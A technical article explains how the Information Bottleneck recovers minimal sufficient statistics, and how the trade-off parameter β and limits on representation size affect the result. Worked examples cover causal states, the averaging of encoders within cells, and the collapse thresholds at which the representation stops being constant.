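# Recovering minimal sufficient statistics with the Information Bottleneck: the effects of the trade-off parameter and of limits on representation size

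## Sufficient statistics and the Information Bottleneck objective

The Information Bottleneck is a method for compressing an input X while keeping the information it contains about a target Y. For example, X might be a photograph of a face and Y the person's name. The method looks for a representation T of X that is as compact as possible and still predicts Y well. *The Information Bottleneck Method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the idea, and early users applied it to grouping words by meaning, sorting documents and studying how neurons encode stimuli. Later researchers used it to reason about what deep neural networks learn.

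The minimal sufficient statistic, an older concept from statistics, is the coarsest summary of data that keeps all the information the data has about a quantity of interest. Under the right conditions, the Information Bottleneck returns exactly this summary. Whether it does depends mostly on the parameter β, which sets the weight of prediction relative to compression, and on how many values the representation T can take. With poor settings, the method can merge inputs that should stay separate, or assign different values to inputs whose differences don't matter for Y. It can even return a constant, which carries no information.

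### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. A variable that always takes the same value has zero.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

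where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. The quantity is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If X is a die roll and Y is whether the roll came up even, then I(X;Y) is 1 bit: Y has 1 bit of entropy and the roll settles it completely.

Now suppose that T depends on X alone, perhaps with some added randomness that has nothing to do with Y. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that T carries no more information about Y than X does. The proof is short. Add up what X and T jointly reveal about Y, in two different orders. Starting with X gives I(X;Y), and T adds nothing after that. Starting with T gives I(T;Y), plus whatever X still adds once T is known, which is I(X;Y|T). The totals must agree, so

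I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The last term is the information about Y lost in going from X to T. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call it the sufficiency deficit. It cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A similar argument shows that I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), so T cannot contain more information about Y than about X.

### Sufficient and minimal

The idea of a lossless summary is older than information theory. Fisher (1922) wrote in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". A statistic is any quantity computed from a sample, and Fisher called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter.

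Coin tosses are the standard example. Someone tosses a coin m times, and it lands heads with unknown probability θ. Any particular sequence with k heads has probability

θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

and the order of the tosses appears nowhere in that formula. With four tosses there are 16 possible sequences, and six of them contain two heads. Given that there were two heads, each of the six has probability 1/6, whether the coin is fair or badly loaded. So once the number of heads is known, the order cannot help anyone estimate θ, and the count is sufficient. Formally, T is sufficient if the distribution of the data given T does not depend on the parameter.

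A sufficient statistic can still contain unnecessary information. The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, and so is the count of heads together with the result of the first toss. *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation* (Lehmann and Scheffé, 1950) sought the sufficient statistic that reduces the problem as far as possible, and defined a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal because it can be computed from any sufficient summary of the tosses.

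They also gave a recipe for building one. Take two possible datasets and divide the probability of the first by the probability of the second. If the ratio is the same for every value of the parameter, put the two datasets in the same group. For two coin sequences with k and k′ heads, the ratio is

(θ/(1 − θ))ᵏ⁻ᵏ′,

which stays constant in θ only when k = k′. The groups are therefore the sequences with equal numbers of heads, as expected.

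### Why the classical version is so restrictive

The count of heads has a very convenient property: it remains a single number however many tosses there are. Most families of distributions have no such summary. Georges Darmois, Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, and Edwin Pitman arrived at this result separately in the mid-1930s. Under some regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists for samples of every size only if the distributions form an exponential family. That means that the log-probability of one observation has the form

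log p(x|θ) = a(x) + b(θ) + η₁(θ)u₁(x) + … + η_r(θ)u_r(x),

with a fixed number r of terms in which the parameter and the data meet.

One direction follows because the log-probabilities of independent observations add. In the sum, each η multiplies the total of the matching u over the sample, so the parameter interacts with the data only through these r totals. For the coin there is one total, the number of heads. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance there are two, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares.

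By the recipe above, two samples belong together when their log-probabilities differ by the same amount at every θ. A sufficient statistic must therefore determine how the sample's total log-probability changes with θ. In an exponential family, r numbers determine that whole curve. Conversely, outside an exponential family, no fixed set of r numbers is enough for samples of every size. For any r, given enough observations, there are r + 1 values of θ at which the changes vary independently as the observations vary. A smooth statistic made of r numbers cannot determine all r + 1 changes.

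This argument depends on smoothness, and Pitman and Koopman both assumed differentiable densities, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971). The theorem also requires that the set of possible outcomes not depend on the parameter. It therefore doesn't apply to numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, whose maximum is sufficient for any sample size although the family is not exponential.

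Sometimes no sufficient statistic is shorter than the data, as an example from Fisher's paper shows. Lines drawn at random through a point at unit distance from a straight line cross it at places that follow what is now known as a Cauchy distribution, with density proportional to 1/(1 + (x − m)²) around an unknown centre m. Fisher pointed out that the average of 100 crossings locates m no better than a single crossing does. No other fixed-size summary is sufficient either. The probability of a sample, as a function of m, is a constant divided by the product of the terms 1 + (xⱼ − m)². That product is a polynomial in m with complex roots xⱼ ± i, so it determines every observation. Two samples therefore fall in the same group only if they contain the same numbers in some order, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of all the data.

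### Grouping inputs by their predictions

Nothing in the definition of sufficiency forces Y to be a parameter. It can be any variable whose joint distribution with X is known, and then the recipe of Lehmann and Scheffé becomes simpler. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|y) / p(x′|y) = [p(y|x) / p(y|x′)] × [p(x) / p(x′)].

The second factor does not involve y, so the ratio is constant in y exactly when p(y|x)/p(y|x′) is. Since both distributions sum to 1 over y, that constant must be 1. Two inputs therefore belong together if and only if they give the same distribution over Y.

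The minimal sufficient statistic S of X for Y is the map that sends each input to its prediction p(y|x). Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, states the general version: this conditional distribution is always sufficient, and every other sufficient statistic determines it. Merging inputs with identical predictions loses no information about Y, but merging inputs with different predictions does, because learning which input had occurred would still change the forecast of Y.

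Inputs belong in the same group only if they give the same distribution over Y. An input that gives Y = 1 with probability 0.9 and another that gives it with probability 0.6 lead to the same best guess but belong to different groups. Armstrong makes the same point about classifiers, where a predicted label is a sufficient statistic only if all inputs that receive it have the same full set of probabilities.

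This version doesn't require an exponential family and exists for any joint distribution, but it may not compress anything. If every input has a slightly different p(y|x), each group contains a single input and S is equivalent to X. Inputs with exactly the same p(y|x) are probably rare in real data, so a method that can also merge inputs with nearly the same predictions would be useful.

### A small example

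The following example is small enough to work out by hand. The input X takes six values, x₁ to x₆, each with probability 1/6. The target Y is 0 or 1, and the probabilities that Y = 1 are, in order,

0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1.

The minimal sufficient statistic groups x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, and x₅ with x₆. These three groups are its *cells*. The ratio p(x|Y=1)/p(x|Y=0) gives the same grouping because it equals 9 in the first cell, 1 in the second and 1/9 in the third.

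The input has entropy H(X) = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits, and the statistic has entropy H(S) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The 1-bit difference identifies which member of the cell occurred and has no bearing on Y.

For the information about Y, note first that Y equals 1 half of the time overall, so H(Y) = 1 bit. After an input from the first or third cell, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.469 bits. After one from the middle cell it is still a full bit. The average is (2/3)(0.469) + (1/3)(1) ≈ 0.646, which leaves

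I(X;Y) ≈ 0.354 bits.

S keeps all the information X carries about Y, so I(S;Y) ≈ 0.354 bits as well. But S needs 1.585 bits about X to do this, because Y remains uncertain even when the cell is known exactly.

### The Information Bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek came to the problem from data compression. Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes how far a signal can be compressed while keeping the error below some limit, but the user must first choose a measure of error, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so speech can be compressed enormously without losing any of the words, yet nobody knows the "correct" error measure for sound waves. They therefore introduced a second variable, here the transcript, and defined the relevant information in the signal as the information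 it provides about that variable.

The method chooses an *encoder*, a rule p(t|x) that assigns each input to one of the values of T. These values are the *codes*. A hard encoder gives each input a single code, and a soft encoder assigns codes at random with fixed probabilities. The encoder sees X and never Y, so the data-processing inequality applies. The best encoder is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

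The first term penalizes each bit of information that T holds about the input, and the second rewards each bit about the target with weight β. The optimal encoder satisfies a set of equations that an iterative algorithm can solve.

The table gives the value of the objective at β = 10 for five encoders in the example.

| Encoder | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
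| Constant: one code for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two codes, with the middle cell split at random between them | 0.667 | 0.216 | −1.50 |
| Two codes, with the middle and last cells merged | 0.918 | 0.256 | −1.64 |
| T = S: one code per cell | 1.585 | 0.354 | −1.96 |
| T = X: one code per input | 2.585 | 0.354 | −0.96 |

Of these five, S scores best at β = 10, although a slightly soft version of S does a little better at any finite β here. T = X has the same information about Y as S but keeps 1 more bit about X, which the objective penalizes. The constant has no information about X or Y, an outcome that researchers call collapse.

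The ranking changes at β = 5, where S scores −0.19 and the encoder that splits the middle cell at random scores −0.41. Moving from the merged encoder to S adds 0.667 bits of information about X and 0.098 bits about Y, or about 0.15 bits about Y for each bit about X. The objective favors such a move only if this ratio exceeds 1/β, which is 0.1 at β = 10 and 0.2 at β = 5.

The same trade-off can be stated without β, as finding the largest I(T;Y) that any encoder can reach with I(X;T) ≤ R. Plotted against R, this maximum is the *information curve*. It starts at the origin, never falls, and flattens as each further bit about X adds less and less information about Y. Tishby and colleagues showed that where the curve is smooth, its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β. The curve levels off at I(X;Y), and the smallest R at which it reaches this value is H(S), because no sufficient representation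 can keep less information about X than the minimal one. In the example, the curve becomes flat at R ≈ 1.585 bits and a height of 0.354.

### Two conventions for β, and one common slip

Readers who go to the literature will find β used in opposite ways. In the original objective it multiplies the information about Y, so a large β favours keeping detail. Many papers on neural networks put the weight on the compression term instead, and often still call it β, so a large value there means *strong* compression. Tavakoli and Bose avoid the clash by writing λ for the weight on compression. They minimise

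H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T), with λ = 1/β.

Multiplying by β gives the original objective plus the constant β H(Y), which does not depend on the encoder, so the two versions have the same solutions. In their experiments, λ ≤ 0.036 counts as weak compression, which corresponds to β of about 28 or more. All values of β below follow the original convention.

The limit of very large β is sometimes described incorrectly. Tishby and colleagues wrote that as β goes to infinity the method moves toward "arbitrarily detailed quantization", and *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) likewise gives T = X as an optimal encoder in that limit. But in the example, T = X scores exactly 1 bit worse than T = S at every finite β, because the two have equal I(T;Y) and differ only in the compression term. They tie only if that term is dropped. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) proved in *Learning and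 generalization with the information bottleneck* that, among the representations with the most information about Y, those with the lowest I(T;X) are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics.

Shamir and colleagues saw this as a way around the restriction to exponential families. At lower β, the method gives approximate versions of the minimal statistic that each keep some fraction of the available information, and these exist for any joint distribution.

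### Why look for this statistic inside a network

A layer of a neural network is a representation in this sense, since the network computes its activations from the input alone. The minimal sufficient statistic is a standard for judging what a layer has learned about a target, such as the correct label, the network's own output or a human concept. If the layer gives the same activations to inputs from two different cells, it has lost information needed to predict the target. If it separates inputs within one cell, it carries information that the prediction does not need. That extra information could be harmless, or it could be something a researcher may want to know about, such as the image background or a speaker's identity. Ordinary training may not remove it. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), networks with too many parameters or too little regularisation may never reach the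 minimal statistic. Task accuracy will not show whether the extra information is present, because S and X predict Y equally well. Tishby and colleagues made a similar point about signals in general when they wrote that understanding one also means "specifying which features of X play a role in the prediction".

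## Why a large trade-off parameter leads to the minimal sufficient statistic

When β is very large, the objective I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) heavily penalizes any loss of information about Y, so the best encoder should be sufficient. It should also be minimal, because extra information about X still raises the objective, even though its relative weight is small. Among encoders with the same information about Y, the one with the least information about X therefore has the lowest objective at every finite β. If they are all sufficient, that encoder is S.

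### The least information among the most predictive representations

The theorem of Shamir and colleagues concerns a two-step problem without β. The first step maximises I(T;Y), and the second minimises I(X;T) among the representations that reach that maximum.

The maximum of I(T;Y) is I(X;Y), which T = X reaches. Any T that reaches it has I(X;Y|T) = 0, so X and Y are independent given T, and T is sufficient.

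Now suppose that T is sufficient and is a function of X. Inputs from different cells must have different codes, or T would lose information about Y, so T determines S. It follows that

I(X;T) = H(T) = H(S) + H(T|S).

The last term is zero only if S also determines T, and then T is S with its values renamed. Any other sufficient T splits at least one cell of S. Merging the pieces keeps T sufficient and lowers I(X;T). In the six-input example, T = X keeps one extra bit, which is H(T|S).

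Shamir and colleagues used the classical definition, in which a statistic is a deterministic function of the data. The Information Bottleneck also allows random encoders. A short proof by Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, covers these too. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

which measures how badly a forecast q fits outcomes that actually follow p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The information about Y that an encoder loses, I(X;Y|T), is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) over the pairs of input and code that occur. If the loss is zero, every term in this average is zero, so each code makes exactly the same prediction as every input that can receive it. The code therefore reveals the cell, and

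I(X;T) = H(S) + I(X;T|S) ≥ H(S).

The two sides are equal when the code carries no information about which member of the cell occurred. A random encoder can satisfy this condition with several interchangeable codes for one cell, so the solution is unique only up to such duplicates.

### From the two-step problem to a large β

The Information Bottleneck itself uses a single objective with a finite β. To connect the two problems, compare the best encoder at some β, written T_β, with S. The objective at S is H(S) − β I(X;Y), and the best encoder cannot do worse. Rearranging gives

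I(X;T_β) + β [I(X;Y) − I(T_β;Y)] ≤ H(S).

Neither term on the left can be negative, so neither can exceed H(S). The best encoder therefore keeps no more information about X than S does, and it loses at most H(S)/β bits of information about Y. In the example, H(S) is about 1.585 bits. At β = 100 the best encoder loses at most 0.016 of the 0.354 bits available, and at β = 1,000 it loses at most 0.0016.

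As β grows without limit, the loss of relevant information shrinks to zero, so for a finite set of inputs the best encoders approach a sufficient one. That limit has at most H(S) bits about X, and a sufficient representation with so little information must be minimal. The argument assumes that S is among the allowed representations. If a cap allows fewer codes than there are cells, S is excluded and the bound fails.

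### Causal states and Salmon's relevance basis

Physicists and a philosopher had already found the same grouping in other ways. Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and colleagues developed to describe structure in time series, puts two histories in the same *causal state* if they give the same distribution over all possible futures.

For example, take a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which a 1 is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. There are infinitely many possible histories, but only the last symbol affects what comes next. The process therefore has two causal states, one for histories that end in 0, with probability 2/3, and one for those that end in 1, with probability 1/3. The entropy of the causal states is about 0.918 bits, but the past contains only about 0.252 bits of information about the future. The six-input example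 had the same kind of gap between H(S) and I(X;Y).

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are the simplest states that predict the future as well as the full history does. A grouping that put histories from two causal states together would predict less well, because its forecast for that group would mix two different distributions, and such a mixture has higher entropy than the average entropy of its parts. Any grouping that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide them, which increases the entropy of the states. The simplest grouping that predicts this well is unique, apart from histories that have zero probability.

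Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) then connected this theory to the Information Bottleneck in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. When the output depends only on the current input, two inputs are in the same causal state if they give the same distribution over Y. These states are the cells of S. Shalizi and Crutchfield concluded that the bottleneck method should return them in the limit of large β. They also pointed out that the order of optimisation matters, because minimising complexity before maximising prediction gives a single state that predicts nothing.

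Their note relied on the definitions and did not prove that the bottleneck solutions converge. They remarked that it was not obvious whether the iterative algorithm of Tishby and colleagues would still be valid in the limit. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) later proved convergence for time series in *Optimal Causal Inference*. As the weight on compression goes to zero, the encoder assigns each history with certainty to the code whose forecast is closest to its own. That code is the history's causal state, because their forecasts are identical. The proof assumes that the codes already include the causal states. The H(S)/β bound removes the need for this assumption in finite problems, because it applies to the best encoder whatever codes it uses.

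Shalizi and Crutchfield also reported an earlier version of the idea, the *statistical relevance basis*, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon developed in books published in 1971 and 1984 as part of an account of scientific explanation. It divides cases into the largest classes within which every case has the same probability of the outcome. If the chance of recovering from an infection depends on the strain and the drug but not on eye colour, the classes distinguish strains and drugs and ignore eye colour, and two combinations of strain and drug with the same chance of recovery go into one class. Salmon wanted to clarify what causation means, and according to Shalizi and Crutchfield nobody seems to have noticed the link to sufficient statistics.

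The word "causal" is stronger than the construction justifies. A barometer reading can help define the cells for tomorrow's weather without causing the weather. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in the weakest sense that mathematics allows.

### Averaging an encoder within each cell

The results so far describe what happens when β is large. Armstrong proved a result for every β, using a simple change to the encoder. Take any encoder p(t|x) and replace it, within each cell s, by its average over the inputs in that cell:

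q(t|s) = Σ p(x|s) p(t|x), summed over the inputs x in s.

Every input in the cell now uses the same probabilities q(t|s).

This change does not affect I(T;Y). Inputs in the same cell give the same distribution over Y, so within a cell Y is independent of X and of any code computed from X. Given the cell, the joint probability of a code and an outcome is therefore q(t|s) p(y|s) both before and after the averaging. Summing over cells gives the same joint distribution of T and Y, and hence the same mutual information.

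The information about X does change. Because X determines S,

I(X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T|S).

Averaging preserves the joint distribution of S and T, so the first term on the right stays the same. The second term becomes zero because the code no longer depends on which member of the cell occurred. The objective therefore falls by I(X;T|S) for every β.

In the six-input example, T = X before averaging. Afterward, x₁ and x₂ each receive code 1 or code 2 with equal probability, and the inputs in the other two cells share their codes in the same way. I(T;Y) is still 0.354 bits, but I(X;T) falls from 2.585 to 1.585 bits, the same as for S, even though all six codes remain in use.

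Any encoder with I(X;T|S) greater than zero can be improved in this way, so at every β, each optimal encoder depends on X only through S. With the true distribution, an optimal encoder therefore never separates inputs within a cell, although at a low β it may merge cells. The result also holds under a cardinality cap, because averaging uses only the codes that the encoder already had. If a learned representation does split cells, there must be another cause, such as probabilities estimated from limited data or an optimiser that has not found the minimum.

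Armstrong also derived a version for near-optimal encoders. If an encoder's objective is within δ of the best possible value, the encoder has at most δ of information about differences within cells. This bound does not depend on β or on the number of irrelevant features in X.

In an example from Nikolaou (2026), *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, the input consists of a number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits unrelated to the label, for a total entropy of 19 bits. The label shows whether Z is at least 4, but it is flipped with probability 0.2 when Z is even and 0.1 when Z is odd. This gives four equally likely predictions, so H(S) is 2 bits. The input and S both carry about 0.405 bits of information about the label, so a copy of the input scores 17 bits worse than S at every β. S does better than a constant once β exceeds about 4.9, while a copy of the input does so only above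 about 47.

Earlier papers contain parts of this result. Armstrong credits Peter Harremoës and Tishby, who in 2007 sketched the argument for inputs that take finitely many values and consist of a relevant part and an irrelevant part. For time series, *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) showed that compressing the past to keep information about the future is equivalent to compressing its causal states. The target can also be simplified by replacing the future with the causal states of the process run backwards.

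The reduction also does not depend on measuring prediction by mutual information. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) gives a version for Chernoff information, which measures how quickly the probability of error falls as more observations are used to decide between two hypotheses. In that version, compressing X is never better than compressing its minimal sufficient statistic.

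Armstrong's theorem requires an exactly sufficient statistic, but Tavakoli and Bose give bounds for approximate ones. Suppose that a summary of X loses ε of the information about Y, and that the encoder sees only this summary. At every λ, the best value of H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T) then rises by at most an amount that depends on ε and the number of possible labels. This guarantee is weak. With two labels and a loss of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the bound is about 0.26 nats, or 26 times the information lost. For finite inputs, the actual increase approaches ε as λ goes to zero, so even a large β does not remove the loss.

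### The limit is different from β = ∞

In the six-input example, T = X scored 1 bit worse than S at every finite β, and the two tied only without the compression term. Still and colleagues give the general formula, for the objective divided by β. For any hard encoder that keeps all the predictive information, the disadvantage relative to the causal states is

(1/β) [H(T) − H(S)].

At β = ∞, all sufficient encoders are equally good, including T = X, so maximising prediction alone does not recover the minimal sufficient statistic S. At finite β, T = X is not a solution, and the best encoders approach S as β grows.

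Shamir and colleagues proved the correct result, but earlier in the paper they say that I(X;T) = H(X) at the far end of the information curve. That is true only if every input gives a different prediction, so that S is equivalent to X.

In the example, the gap in the original objective between S and T = X stays at 1 bit, while the size of the objective grows as 0.354β. Once β passes about 3 million, the gap is less than a millionth of the objective, and a solver with that relative tolerance could stop at either. Raising β as far as possible is therefore a poor way to compute the minimal statistic.

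### Why the encoder stays soft at finite β

At finite β the best encoder usually only approximates S. Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal encoder must satisfy

p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))] / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the divergence is in nats. An input is likely to receive a code whose prediction is close to its own, and the probability falls exponentially as the predictions move apart. The input enters this formula only through p(y|x), so inputs in the same cell have the same code probabilities, as Armstrong's theorem requires. Tavakoli and Bose point out that an algorithm that applies the formula repeatedly has this property after its first update, whatever the starting point.

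Suppose that every p(y|x) assigns positive probability to every value of Y. Each code's prediction is an average of these distributions, so it also assigns positive probability to every value. All the divergences are then finite, and the exponential is never zero. Every input therefore has a positive probability of being assigned to each code in use, so the encoder cannot be exactly hard.

In the six-input example, consider an input with a 0.9 probability that Y = 1, and suppose that the codes make the same predictions as the three cells. The divergence from this input's prediction to that of the middle code is

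0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats.

At β = 20, the middle code has a weight of about exp(−20 × 0.368) ≈ 0.0006 relative to the correct code, compared with about 0.025 at β = 10 and about one in a hundred million at β = 50. Errors in the other direction are rarer because the divergence is not symmetric. An input from the middle cell is 0.511 nats from the 0.9-code, so that code has a relative weight of about 0.00004 at β = 20.

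The optimal encoder is soft at any finite β. If an encoder sends a small fraction δ of a cell's inputs to the wrong code, I(X;T) falls by an amount of order δ ln(1/δ), while I(T;Y) falls only by an amount of order δ. The ratio of these reductions is of order ln(1/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. So however large β is, some δ is small enough that the reduction in I(X;T) exceeds β times the reduction in I(T;Y).

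When two cells have similar predictions, a hard assignment requires a much larger β. If the probabilities that Y = 1 are 0.50 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005 nats. Even with codes that match the two cells exactly, reducing the weight of the wrong code to one in a thousand requires a β of about 1,400.

The result is different when some outcomes are impossible. If an outcome is possible given an input but has zero probability given a code, the divergence is infinite and the encoder never assigns that code to that input. When X fully determines Y, the best encoder can therefore be deterministic at finite β.

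### Is the trade-off arbitrary?

The bottleneck method gives up 1/β bits of predictive information to save one bit of complexity. Shalizi and Crutchfield objected that this linear trade-off has no deeper justification, and they called both it and the particular value of β "*ad hoc* choices". They thought the method suits lossy data compression, but for describing the structure of a natural process they preferred causal states, which keep all the predictive information and have no parameter to set.

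Still and colleagues agreed that the linear trade-off was an ad hoc assumption, but argued that it is much better justified once one can show that it leads to the causal states in the limit, and that it also works well in applications. The limit matters because an objective that gave the wrong answer when prediction was weighted most heavily would be hard to defend.

The limit is also S if the objective uses the square of I(X;T) in place of I(X;T). Comparing the best encoder with S, as before, shows that the encoder loses at most H(S)²/β of the information about Y and still has no more than H(S) bits about X. The same limit holds for other increasing functions of I(X;T). Armstrong's averaging argument still applies, because averaging lowers I(X;T) and leaves I(T;Y) unchanged.

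The reply therefore supports S as the limit for large β, but it does less to justify any particular intermediate β. The right β depends on what the representation is for.

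## How the trade-off parameter sets the resolution, from collapse to full detail

As β rises from zero, the best representation in the six-input example changes from a constant to two codes and then to three. The table shows the optimal encoder at each stage. Its second column gives the *effective cardinality*, the number of codes in use that give different predictions about Y.

| β | Effective cardinality | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits |
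|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| Limit of large β | 3 | 1.585 | 0.354 |

At β = 3 the two codes correspond loosely to the outer cells. The encoder assigns about 90% of inputs from the 0.9 cell to one code and about 90% of inputs from the 0.1 cell to the other. It assigns inputs from the middle cell to either code with equal probability. A third code, for the middle cell, appears at about β = 4.3. The encoder then has enough codes to represent S, and increasing β further only makes the assignments more certain.

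### Where collapse ends

For β ≤ 1 a constant is always among the best encoders. T cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(X;T) ≥ 0,

and a constant scores exactly zero. If β is below 1, any encoder that carries information about X scores worse than that.

Collapse can persist well above β = 1. An encoder beats the constant encoder only if I(X;T) < β I(T;Y), so it must provide more than 1/β bits about Y for each bit about X. The collapse threshold β₀ is therefore the reciprocal of the largest ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) that any encoder can achieve. An encoder that beats the constant encoder at one β also beats it at every larger β, so there is only one threshold. On the information curve, the largest ratio is the slope at the origin, where the curve is steepest.

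The hard encoders in the earlier table for this example do not come close to the best ratio. For S the ratio is 0.22. Merging the middle and last cells raises it to 0.28, and splitting the middle cell at random between two codes raises it to 0.32. That ratio would put the threshold at about 3.1, but in the table above a softer encoder already beats the constant encoder at β = 3. In this example the ratio rises as the encoder becomes noisier, and it is highest for encoders that carry almost no information.

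### Maximal correlation

To find the best ratio for such encoders, start from a constant and change it slightly. Take two codes and assign them with probabilities

p(t|x) = ½ [1 ± ε h(x)],

where ε is small and h is any function of the input with mean zero. Given an outcome y, the codes then have probabilities ½ [1 ± ε E(h|y)], where E(h|y) is the average of h over the inputs that go with y. At ε = 0 both informations are zero, and their first derivatives are zero too, so the leading terms are of second order:

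I(X;T) ≈ (ε²/2) Var[h(X)],  I(T;Y) ≈ (ε²/2) Var[E(h|Y)], in nats.

The ratio no longer depends on ε, so the remaining step is to choose h well. A good h varies little overall, but its average changes a lot with Y.

The largest value of this ratio is ρₘ², where ρₘ is the *maximal correlation* of X and Y, the highest ordinary correlation between f(X) and g(Y) over all functions f and g. For a given f, the best g is the average of f given Y, and the squared correlation is then the variance ratio above. A constant encoder therefore stops being a local minimum of the objective once β exceeds 1/ρₘ². The maximal correlation is zero only when X and Y are independent.

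In the six-input example, Y takes only two values, so every function of Y is a shifted and rescaled Y. The best f(X) is the predicted probability that Y = 1. The variance of this probability is (0.4² + 0 + 0.4²)/3 ≈ 0.1067, and the variance of Y is 0.25. So ρₘ² ≈ 0.1067/0.25 ≈ 0.427, and the constant representation becomes unstable at β ≈ 1/0.427 ≈ 2.34.

In general 1/ρₘ² is only an upper limit on the collapse threshold, because a large change to the encoder can improve the objective at a smaller β than a small change can. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that Y is always 0 when X = 0 and a fair coin toss when X = 1. Then ρₘ² = 1/3, so the local test gives β = 3. But an encoder could give a special code to a tiny fraction of the inputs with X = 0 and a common code to everything else. The special code gives 1 bit of information about X. It also raises the probability that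 Y = 0 from 3/4 to 1, which gives log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits about Y. As the special code becomes rarer, the whole encoder's ratio of information about Y to information about X approaches 0.415, the best possible here, so the true threshold is about 2.41. Between 2.41 and 3, an algorithm that makes only small adjustments to a constant encoder would stay at that encoder although a better one exists.

### Which examples set the threshold

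Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied the collapse threshold as a practical problem. They called a dataset learnable at a given β if some encoder does better than a constant one, and they looked for conditions, such as β > 1/ρₘ², that guarantee this without a search over all encoders. They pointed out that information theorists already knew the largest ratio as the hypercontractivity coefficient.

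A simpler condition restricts h to functions that are constant on some subset Ω of the inputs and zero elsewhere. A dataset is learnable if β exceeds

β₀(Ω) = [1/p(Ω) − 1] / [Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1]

for some Ω, where the sum runs over the values of Y. The numerator is small when the subset is large. The denominator is large when the subset predicts some outcome with confidence and that outcome is rare overall. Wu and colleagues named the subset that minimises this expression the *conspicuous subset*, and described it as the largest confident, typical and imbalanced one.

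Two made-up cases show how much the rarity of the outcome matters. Suppose a disease affects 1% of all patients, but half of those in a group containing 1% of patients. The formula gives β₀(Ω) ≈ 4.1. Now suppose everyone in a group of the same size has an outcome that half of all patients have. Then β₀(Ω) = 99, even though the prediction for the group is perfect.

This condition is weaker than the one based on maximal correlation because each input can only be in or out of a subset. In the six-input example, the best subset is an outer cell or, equivalently, its complement, and the formula gives 3.125, compared with 2.34 from maximal correlation. The h that gives 2.34 is 1 on the first cell, 0 on the middle cell and −1 on the last.

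The formula leads to an estimation algorithm, which starts by training an ordinary classifier to estimate p(y|x) for every example. For each class, the algorithm sorts the examples by the probability of that class and searches for the run of consecutive examples with the lowest β₀(Ω). The smallest value over all classes is the estimate, and a researcher can start a sweep of β near it.

The first tests used artificial data from two well-separated Gaussian clusters with randomly flipped labels. The networks trained on a variational version of the objective, which replaces the two mutual information terms with approximations that a network can compute. With the true p(y|x), the algorithm's estimates were generally slightly above the threshold β at which the networks began to learn, and generally closer to it than those from an existing method for estimating the hypercontractivity coefficient.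 When a neural network had to estimate p(y|x), both methods worked at low noise, but the new algorithm was more accurate at high noise. Wu and colleagues also moved the clusters closer together without adding label noise, and the threshold rose as the overlap grew.

For two equally common classes whose labels flip with probability r, the threshold β is 1/(1 − 2r)², or 2.78 at a flip rate of 20%. Wu and colleagues trained networks at this noise level to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and accuracy stayed at chance until β reached 3.25. The networks themselves may account for part of this gap. In other runs on these digits, networks with 128 units per layer started to learn at a larger β than networks with 512, which Wu and colleagues attributed to insufficient capacity. They also reported thresholds near 500 for very noisy labels, a value the formula gives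 at a flip rate of about 47.8%.

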